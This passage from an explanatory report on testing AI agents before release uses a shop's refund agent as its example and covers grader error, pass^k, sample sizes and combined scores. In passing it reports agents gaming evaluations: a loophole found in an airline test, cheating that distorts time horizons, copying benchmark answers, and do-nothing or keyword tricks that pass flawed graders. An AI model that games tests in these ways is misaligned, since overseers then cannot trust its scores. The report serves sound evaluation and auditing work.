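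These rates also show how far the agent's score is off. If s is the share of good trials that the grader passes, f is the share of bad trials that it passes, and o is the pass rate it reports, then the true pass rate p is:

p = (o − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the model grades a new batch and reports a pass rate of 95%. With s = 0.978 and f = 0.60, the true rate is about 93%. But the shop estimated f from only 20 bad trials, so f could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.78, which puts the true pass rate between about 86% and 95%. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new batch.

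The shop can reduce this uncertainty by showing the grader more bad trials. It can take them from an earlier, weaker version of the agent, or add mistakes to good trajectories. It should then report the two error rates separately, because overall agreement and kappa both change with the proportion of bad trials in the sample. If the grader keeps missing the same kind of failure, the shop should rewrite its criteria, or give the job to code or a person, then validate the new arrangement on fresh trials.

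All this mainly requires people's time, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that directs that time to the doubtful cases. Two models from different companies labelled 150 trajectories. People then reviewed all 74 on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 from the 76 on which they agreed. The sample is needed because two models can make the same mistake, and reviewing only their disagreements would miss it.

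### Good scores and unusable work

A perfectly accurate grader can still measure too little. The best evidence of this comes from software development, where automatic tests are common and experienced developers can judge the same work.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. For each task, a person had already written a solution and tests. The agent couldn't see the tests, and it passed all of them in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that the project could accept without changes.

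Only four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers typically spent on a task. The agent's work was therefore useful as a draft. METR calls these time estimates very rough and notes that both projects have unusually high standards.

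For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes came from five models and addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only about 68% of them, which shows how much such judgments vary.

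METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

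The agents did better in the second study than in the first, probably for two reasons. The tasks were much smaller, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines of code. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing submissions in the first study had shared.

Neither study shows that agents cannot produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

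Given these studies, a company might reasonably use such an agent to draft changes that a developer reviews, but a high test score would not justify letting it change the code without review. Regularly reviewing work that passed the tests would have revealed the gap. The shop should have an experienced employee read a random sample of the refund trials that passed and say whether they would have been happy to send each reply. It should also mix in some chats that its best staff handled, without labelling them. If the reviewer rejects a third of those too, the review standard is unclear or too strict.

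### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test in which Claude found its loophole, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Its grader compares the database at the end of the trial with the state it should be in. After a correct refusal, nothing in the database should have changed.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned nothing. It passed every task in which the database was supposed to stay unchanged, so it scored 38% on the airline set and 6% on the retail set. An agent built on GPT-4o that talked to customers and looked up bookings had scored 35% on the airline set. An agent that did nothing but print all the data it could reach scored 40%, because some tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the reply.

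If a third of the shop's test cases were refusals and it checked only the payments, an agent that had crashed would score about 33%, because a refusal requires no payment. The shop might consider a score of 60% a reasonable start even though the agent handled only 40% of the valid refunds correctly. The shop's success rule prevents this by also requiring the agent to read the order and the policy and send an accurate message.

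The shop can catch this kind of fault in minutes. Before testing the real agent, it should run one that does nothing, one that refuses everybody, one that pays everybody and one that hands over every chat. The first should score zero. The others may earn some points legitimately, since handing over a chat is sometimes right, but the shop should report their scores beside the real agent's. If one of them scores higher than expected, the shop should find out why.

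The do-nothing agent exposed one of many problems Zhu and colleagues found when they applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability the test was meant to measure, or fail despite having it, and the grader could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task in seven as well. None of the ten met all of the checklist's standards for reporting results.

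A faulty grader can also exaggerate danger. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. This raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points, enough to make a company restrict a model that could not carry out the attack.

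### Failures that were the test's fault

Dong and colleagues examined 150 trajectories that had been graded as failures on five public benchmarks for agents that use websites and desktop software. They found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. In most of the wrong verdicts, the agent had succeeded but the grader had rejected its answer. In the rest, the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

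In WebArena, which often compares text, five of the 23 fail verdicts were wrong. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 fails from WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, much as the shop checks its payments. This is encouraging for checks on records, though 24 is a small sample.

The shop can find similar mistakes by reading its failed trials. But correcting only failures can only raise its score, so it should read a sample of passes with equal care. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and cannot say how many passes in these benchmarks were wrong.

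### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a carefully checked version of an older test. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 coding problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of those 500 were still faulty.

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

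OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for o3, and the 59.4% it found faulty come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the full set was faulty, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that the tests had rejected and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. These results are compatible because the faults are concentrated among the problems that models keep failing.

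The best models were scoring about 81% at the time. If 16% of the problems were nearly impossible to pass fairly, a fair score could hardly exceed 84%, and small differences between leading models meant very little. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their published solutions, which had probably been in its training data. A company that chose a model by its rank on this test might have been selecting for memorization.

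It would have helped to catch the faulty tests if someone who hadn't seen the reference solution had written a different one from the task description alone. If such a solution is correct and still fails, the test is too strict. Private cases would have helped with the leaked answers, and the shop can draw them from its past chats, which have never been public.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Engineers working separately, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the true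 figure could be higher.

The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The models may also have copied answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

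A company relying on this benchmark could therefore reject an agent for failing tests that no correct solution would pass, or release one whose half-finished work passed. A high score would not be good evidence for release, so the company would need to test the agent on the company's own tasks. Running the tests on deliberately incomplete solutions would have exposed the weak ones. If a solution with half the feature missing still passes, the test needs more checks.

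Looking for such faults no longer takes months of expert time. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system in which language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution and grader. In one scientific benchmark, the system found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. It also found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified in part of another benchmark. A full audit of 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15.

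Models cannot yet replace human reviewers, though. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, weak test coverage was the fault engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Weak coverage lets bad work pass, so it is the most important fault to catch before deciding on a release. The shop could have a model audit every test case and then have an employee examine the cases it flags, the cases the agent always fails and a random sample of the cases it passes.

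## Measuring how reliably the agent does the job

Suppose the refund agent passes 75% of its trials. The shop still doesn't know whether the agent would pass the same cases again tomorrow, or how different the score would have been with another set of cases. The shop has to repeat its trials to answer the first question and test more cases to answer the second.

### At least one success, or success every time

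Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated trials. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds. The second, pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its chance of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

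The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer can ask an agent for five versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes, so pass@5 describes how useful the agent is. This works only if someone can tell which attempt is good and the bad ones do no harm. Refunds meet neither condition, and paying the right customer on the second attempt does not recover the money sent to a stranger on the first. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that users expect to work every time, such as one that issues refunds.

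A customer normally gets one trial, so the chance that the agent serves them well is the plain success rate, or pass^1. The shop needs pass^k to find out whether customers with the same request get the same treatment. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. The airline could face complaints, and possibly legal claims, from the customers it turned down.

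### Three agents with the same average

The formula p^k applies only when the agent has the same success rate on every task. These three invented agents all average 75%:

| Agent | Success rate on individual tasks | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| B | 100% on three quarters of tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 100% on half of tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 94% | 56% |

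Retrying would help A but not B. If B's failures were as easy to recognise as the gift-card requests, the shop could route them to its staff. Testing each task once would not reveal any difference between the three.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for simulated customer service. If an agent passes c of n trials of a task, their estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

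Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The final figure is the average over all tasks. Suppose the refund agent passes six of eight trials of one case. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight trials, 20 contain only passes, so the estimate is 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed 75% pass rate would give 42%. This shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky run raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

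The best agent in the 2024 study, built on GPT-4o, passed about 61% of trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only about 2% if it had been like agent A, with a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had been like agent B. The agent therefore fell between the two, passing some tasks nearly every time and many others only some of the time. The customer's goal and the database were the same in every trial of a task, so results varied between trials only because the conversations went differently.

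Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026) reports it on τ-bench and on τ-trait, an extension with more varied customers and two more industries. CAR-bench, a 2026 agent competition, uses pass^3 as part of the ranking in one of its tracks. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the latest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still often failed to repeat a success.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

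Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability using twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions, that cover more than repeated success. They found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Run each task five times and compare the results, actions and costs |
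| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Reword the request, make tools fail, rename data fields and change date formats |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare that with the result |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model look for violations in the trajectory and rate their severity |

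To measure consistency of results, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over the tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all of them or fails all of them, but only 0.04 if it passes three. In the table of invented agents, B would score 1 and A would score 0.25. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so this metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

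Consistency of results was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. A team that switches to a larger model for its accuracy should therefore measure consistency again.

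In the robustness tests, most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The rewording lowered performance more on GAIA, the benchmark of general research tasks, than in customer service. Customers often write to a refund agent this way, so the shop should keep their original spelling in the test cases.

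The good result for failing tools is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of calls. The researchers also say their tests cover only some of the disruptions an agent would meet in use.

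Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It has generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse. An agent that claims 75% confidence in every chat and is right in 75% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence wouldn't help an employee decide which refunds to check.

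Recent models also broke fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake the shop most needs to measure.

The overall finding that reliability has lagged depends partly on what the researchers chose to count. Two thirds of the consistency score comes from how similar the agent's actions and costs are across runs. Some differences between runs wouldn't matter to the shop, since the refund agent may read the policy before or after it reads the order. An auditor might care, because a varying process is harder to check. The finding that agents often fail to repeat a success does not depend on the researchers' choice.

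Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability needs separate measurement, even if a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so the difference between A and B still matters.

The study has other limits. The researchers set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are at normal settings. They also used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Removing those 24 raised accuracy and predictability but did not reliably improve consistency, so the errors don't explain the inconsistent results. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for each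 model.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how an agent's success rate changes as tasks get longer. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's success rate on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to how long a person would need, which may be very different from how long the agent takes.

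On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The gap is large because the agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles, so they take about 3.4 doublings to drop from 4:1 at 27 minutes to 1:1 at 4 hours 49 minutes.

The same curve would put the 95% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 95% of the time, at about two minutes. This figure is only an extrapolation, and a few faulty short tasks could change it a lot. Still, it shows why the 50% horizon doesn't justify leaving an agent alone with four-hour jobs.

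METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Models can also distort the figures by cheating.

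The 80% horizon is growing quickly too. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that rate continues and the ratio between the two horizons stays as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon will reach the current 50% horizon in about 14 months.

These figures are useful for comparing models and following progress, but the shop can't use them to decide whether to release its agent. METR's tasks are mostly software work. An employee might settle a refund in five minutes, but the agent could still fail by misreading the policy or believing a customer's lie, and neither mistake has much to do with the length of the task.

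### How much a small test can show

The shop has to measure the success rate on its own cases, and a small number of cases leaves a lot of doubt. If the agent passes 20 out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The calculation starts from the chance of seeing no failures. If the agent fails a fraction f of all cases, it passes one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − f. It passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

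(1 − f)^n = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 20, f is 13.9%, so an agent that fails 14% of cases would pass all 20 by luck about one time in twenty. The approximation 3/n gives 15% here and gets more accurate as n grows. The 95% is how often this method gives a limit above the true failure rate, not the chance that this particular agent's failure rate is below 14%.

The shop can turn the formula round to find how many cases it needs. To support a reliability of R with no failures, it needs R^n to be at most 0.05, so:

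n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability, that is 58.4, so the shop needs 59 cases. For 99%, it needs 299. For 99.9%, it needs 2,995.

A rule that allows no failures is harsh on good agents. An agent that is really 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of passing 59 cases in a row, so the shop would reject it almost half the time. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same claim:

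| Failures allowed | Cases needed to support 95% | Cases needed to support 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With 124 cases and up to two failures allowed, the 99% reliable agent would pass about 87% of the time.

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 59 cases, sees a failure and then adds 34 more to reach the second row, it has given the agent two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds. Testing many versions causes a similar problem. An agent that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test. If the shop tests ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

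When there are failures, the usual way to express the uncertainty is a confidence interval. If the agent passes 18 of 20 cases, the observed rate is 90%, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from about 70% to 97%. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its formula is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

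The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103% for the same result. It is unreliable for small samples with scores near 100%, and a team about to release an agent hopes for scores that high.

With 180 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many cases. With only 20 cases each, a difference between 18 and 19 passes is no reason for the shop to choose one agent over another.

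All these calculations assume that the grader is right, and collecting more cases does not make up for a poor grader. The model grader in the earlier example missed 60% of bad trials, so even if it passes all 59 cases, the agent's true failure rate could still be about 12%.

### When 300 trials are not 300 cases

Suppose the shop has only ten test cases, runs each one 30 times, and all 300 trials pass. It has learned only that the agent can handle those ten cases. It can't conclude that the agent is at least 99% reliable, even though it has more than the 299 clean results required for that claim.

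Agent B fails a quarter of all cases every time it tries them, but there is a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) that ten randomly chosen cases include none of these. If that happens, B will pass all 300 trials, and it would also pass 3,000 trials of the same ten cases. Repeating a case reduces the uncertainty about that case but not about the cases the shop left out.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If each case has m trials, then N trials in total are worth about:

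N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between trials of the same case. It is 0 if one trial's result doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if all trials of a case have the same result. For ten cases with 30 trials each, the effective sample size is 300 if ρ is 0, about 19 if ρ is 0.5, and 10 if ρ is 1. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues ran 130 basic customer service trials of each model, but on only 26 different tasks.

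Different cases can also be related. If one customer sends five refund requests, the requests probably share a writing style, a delivery address and any oddity in the account, so an agent that misreads the first is more likely to misread the others. The same formula applies, with m as the number of cases per customer. If the shop has 300 chats from 60 customers, five from each, and ρ is 0.3, the chats are equivalent to about 136 independent cases. Chats about the same faulty product or delayed delivery also count for fewer independent cases.

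READY, by Chatrath and colleagues, explicitly assumes that test cases are independent draws from the population, and approves an agent only if held-out cases statistically support the target. The simplest way for the shop to meet this assumption is to include only one chat per customer and limit the number from any one incident. If that leaves too few chats, the shop can use every chat but calculate its uncertainty by customer, for example by repeatedly drawing random sets of customers, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies.

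For a fixed number of trials, testing as many different cases as possible, once each, gives the best estimate of the overall success rate. Repeating a case shows whether the agent fails it every time or only sometimes. The shop could run 300 cases from 300 customers once each, then choose 30 of them at random and run each of those ten times. It should also repeat every case the agent failed, but leave those extra trials out of the overall score, because otherwise the most difficult cases would count more than once.

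### Rare failures that do serious damage

Testing on random cases is a poor way to measure rare failures. Suppose the agent sends money to an impostor in one chat out of 10,000. A test of 300 random chats has a 3% chance of including such a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 random chats with no failures.

The shop can do better by testing the dangerous situation directly. Suppose its fraud records suggest that one chat in 200 comes from an impostor. If the shop writes 299 different impostor cases and the agent refuses to pay in all of them, the agent's failure rate with impostors is probably below 1%. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/100 gives an upper limit of about one wrong payment in 20,000 chats. This supports a stronger claim with about a hundredth of the cases.

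Unlike the random test, this estimate requires the shop to know how often impostors appear, and its fraud records include only those it caught. It also requires test cases that resemble real attempts at fraud. If an employee writes one impostor script and changes the name 299 times, the shop effectively has one case. Real impostors also change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a limit based on last year's fraud may not hold for long.

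Targeted tests can cover only the situations somebody has thought of. For the refund agent, the tests should include an impostor who knows the order number, a payment system that times out after sending the money, and a customer who asks for a $240 refund in three parts. The shop should report the results for each situation separately, with the number of cases. If the agent pays even one impostor, the shop needs to know, and it couldn't learn that from an overall score of 299 out of 300.

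## Combining the measurements into one score, and when not to

The shop now has a success rate, a measure of how often the agent repeats a success, separate results for impostors and payment faults, a customer rating and a cost per chat. Its success rule already combines several checks within each trial, and failing any one of them fails the trial. Combining results across the whole test is harder because some matter far more than others, and an agent can be excellent on one and poor on another.

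### Means, lowest scores and separate minimums

Suppose the shop is comparing two versions of its agent, with these invented scores:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 98 | 87 |
| Same result when repeated | 96 | 88 |
| Clear closing messages | 95 | 86 |
| Impostors refused | 60 | 85 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 85.6 | 86.5 |
| **Lowest score** | 60 | 85 |

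A weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. If the weights are equal, a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on any other. Version 1 pays four impostors in ten and is 25 points worse at refusing them, but it still has the higher mean because it is 28 points better on the other three scores combined.

A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For four equally weighted scores, that is the fourth root of their product:

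(98 × 96 × 95 × 60)^(1/4) = 85.6

With a geometric mean, a 10% fall in one score takes an 11% rise in another to offset it, so a low score lowers the combined score more than it would with an arithmetic mean. Version 2 now leads, but by less than a point, which is too small to reflect the difference between paying 15% of impostors and paying 40%. The shop shouldn't release either version.

Using the lowest score as the overall score prevents a high score on one measurement from making up for a low score on another. But improving any of the other scores doesn't raise the overall score, and an 85 for tone counts the same as an 85 for stopping fraud. If there are many scores, one may also be the lowest only by chance in testing.

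A team can set a separate minimum for each score. In Microsoft's published example for a medium-risk customer-support agent, release is blocked if the agent scores below 95% on safety and personal data, 80% on factual accuracy, or 75% on tone. The possible decisions are to deploy the agent, deploy it with documented limitations, keep improving it, or block it. Microsoft says these figures are starting points to adjust, and advises against basing the decision on "a single universal score".

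An agent can still give up any performance above the minimums, so one that barely clears them all passes just as an excellent one does. Having many minimums also raises the risk of rejecting a good agent by chance. Microsoft's example has eight. If an agent has a 95% chance of clearing each one, independently of the others, it has only a 66% chance of clearing them all.

### Hard blocks

A minimum safety score of 95% still allows one failure in twenty. A hard block stops the release after a single failure of a specified kind, such as a payment to a stranger, regardless of the other scores.

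Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Even a score devoted to safety can hide serious failures. The safety score on Princeton University's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)* is 1 minus the product of the rate of rule violations and their average severity, where the most severe violations count as 1. One agent scores 0.96 even though its violations had an average severity of 0.79, because it broke the rules in only about 5% of trials. Another agent has almost the same score, 0.97, although its violations were much less severe, with an average of 0.54.

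A pass rate also doesn't show how large a mistake is. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough evidence for a safety analysis, which is the reasoning behind a hard block.

Hard blocks also have a flaw, because an agent is more likely to pass them with fewer trials. If the refund agent pays an unverified customer in one of every 1,000 chats on average, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300 trials and a 95% chance in 3,000. This gives a team that wants to pass a reason to test less, so the shop has to fix the number of trials in advance.

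False alarms also become more likely as the number of trials grows. A grader that wrongly reports that the agent paid a stranger in one trial out of 200 has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 trials. An employee should confirm each alarm before the shop blocks the release. If false alarms keep blocking good agents, people will get used to overriding the blocks.

### The ProofAgent Index

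The ProofAgent Index, which Bousetouane published in July 2026, combines a geometric mean with hard blocks. It gives an agent a score from 0 to 100 on each of four dimensions:

- Evaluation: how the agent behaves in tests, including deliberate attempts to make it fail
- Context: the quality of its instructions, tools, reference material and safeguards
- Compliance: the evidence that it meets the laws and policies that apply to it
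- Governance: whether the organisation has an owner, approvals, monitoring and a way to undo a release.

The index is the geometric mean of the four dimension scores, weighted equally unless the user changes the weights. If a hard block applies, the final score cannot exceed 64, one point below the level for release with caveats. Hard blocks include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, misuse of a tool and missing compliance evidence that the organisation requires. The index also caps the score if a whole dimension lacks evidence, so a team can't improve its result by leaving out its weakest area.

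| Result | Readiness band |
|---|---|
| A hard block fired | Blocked |
| Below 65 | Not ready |
| 65 to below 85 | Ready with caveats |
| 85 or above | Ready |

The software reports the score before and after the cap. The uncapped score is useful because a blocked agent's capped score can stay at 64 while the agent improves.

With a geometric mean, high scores on the other dimensions can still offset a low behaviour score more than one might expect. An agent with 100 on the other three dimensions would reach 65 with a behaviour score of only 18, and 85 with a behaviour score of 52. With an arithmetic mean, it could reach 65 with a behaviour score of zero and 85 with 40. The index therefore relies heavily on its hard blocks to stop agents that are well documented but behave badly.

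### Two agents that both score 80

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve agents, covering two sectors, three language models and two levels of context. For each agent, he calculated the index from 25 conversation turns and then ran a held-out exam of ten turns with different traps. Two of the agents received the same score:

| | Healthcare agent | Finance agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluation (behaviour) | 52.04 | 96 |
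| Context | 92 | 72 |
| Compliance | 92 | 75 |
| Governance | 93 | 79 |
| Arithmetic mean | 82.26 | 80.50 |
| ProofAgent Index | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Held-out exam | Failed | Passed |

The healthcare agent used a small model (8 billion parameters) and the finance agent used a medium-sized one (70 billion). Both had the better of the two contexts. The agent that failed scores higher on the arithmetic mean, and the two only tie on the geometric mean.

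The healthcare agent did not trigger a hard block, even though insufficient capability for the level of risk is one of the listed conditions. Both agents were therefore rated "ready with caveats". A third agent in that band also failed its exam.

In a larger test of 10,000 turns, agents with the small model and the better context made a serious mistake on 52% of turns, compared with 0.5% for the medium-sized model. These turns were traps, so the rates don't predict ordinary use, but the difference is far too large to give the two agents the same score.

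A separate minimum of 65 on behaviour would have stopped the healthcare agent and let the finance agent through, but so would any other minimum from 53 to 96. It is easy to find a rule that works after seeing the results. Other agents will score within that range, and the choice of minimum will matter for them.

### Checking the evidence for the index

Bousetouane reports that the index predicts the exam results with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. This is the chance that a randomly chosen agent that passed the exam has a higher index score than a randomly chosen agent that failed, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every agent that passed scored above every agent that failed, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

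Eight of the twelve agents failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs of one failing and one passing agent. The index puts 31 pairs in the right order and ties on the healthcare and finance agents above, so its AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98. Without rounding, the healthcare agent scores 80.002 and the finance agent 79.997, so the index gets that pair wrong and its AUC is 31/32, or 0.97.

Bousetouane also compares the index with simpler predictors and concludes that behaviour alone is a much weaker predictor. The figures in the right-hand column below were calculated for this report from his published table of the twelve agents.

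| Predictor | AUC in the paper | AUC recalculated from the twelve agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluation (behaviour) alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of those two | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the hard-block cap | 0.97 | 0.97, or 0.98 with rounding |
| Index with the hard-block cap | 0.98 | 0.97, or 0.98 with rounding |
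| Lowest of the four scores | not given | 1.00 |

The behaviour score alone separates the agents that passed from those that failed: all eight that failed scored 52.04 or less, and all four that passed scored at least 96. These published scores don't support Bousetouane's claim that the index predicts failure better than behaviour does. He says his comparison uses the same exam results, so either one of his tables contains an error or the comparison used behaviour scores he didn't publish.

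The results also don't show any benefit from the cap. Six agents triggered a hard block, but all six already scored below 57, so the cap of 64 changed none of the twelve agents' scores. Bousetouane credits the cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but rounding makes the same difference.

The experiment's design also makes a high AUC easy to achieve. All six agents with the weaker context failed, so context alone correctly ranks 24 of the 32 pairs. A predictor based only on context would score 0.875. Only the remaining eight pairs really test the index, and it misorders or ties one of them.

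Bousetouane's employer develops the testing software that produced both the index and the exam results. Using different traps for the exam was a sensible precaution, but a fault in the grading could still affect both. He deserves credit for publishing the scores, because nobody could have checked the claims without them.

The exam was ten more turns of behaviour, so it isn't surprising that a behaviour score predicted it well. These results don't show that behaviour is all that matters for readiness, because the exam could not measure the danger of having nobody available on a Saturday to switch off the payment tool. Testing whether governance scores are useful would require following deployed agents and recording how often things went wrong and how quickly people stopped them.

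### Is one number worth having?

A single score makes it easy to compare versions of an agent, follow progress from week to week and set a release rule that software can apply. It also limits wishful thinking, because a team with a dozen separate measures can nearly always find one that improved and argue that it is the one that matters. Agreeing on a formula before the test makes the team decide how much of a loss on one measure it would accept for a gain on another.

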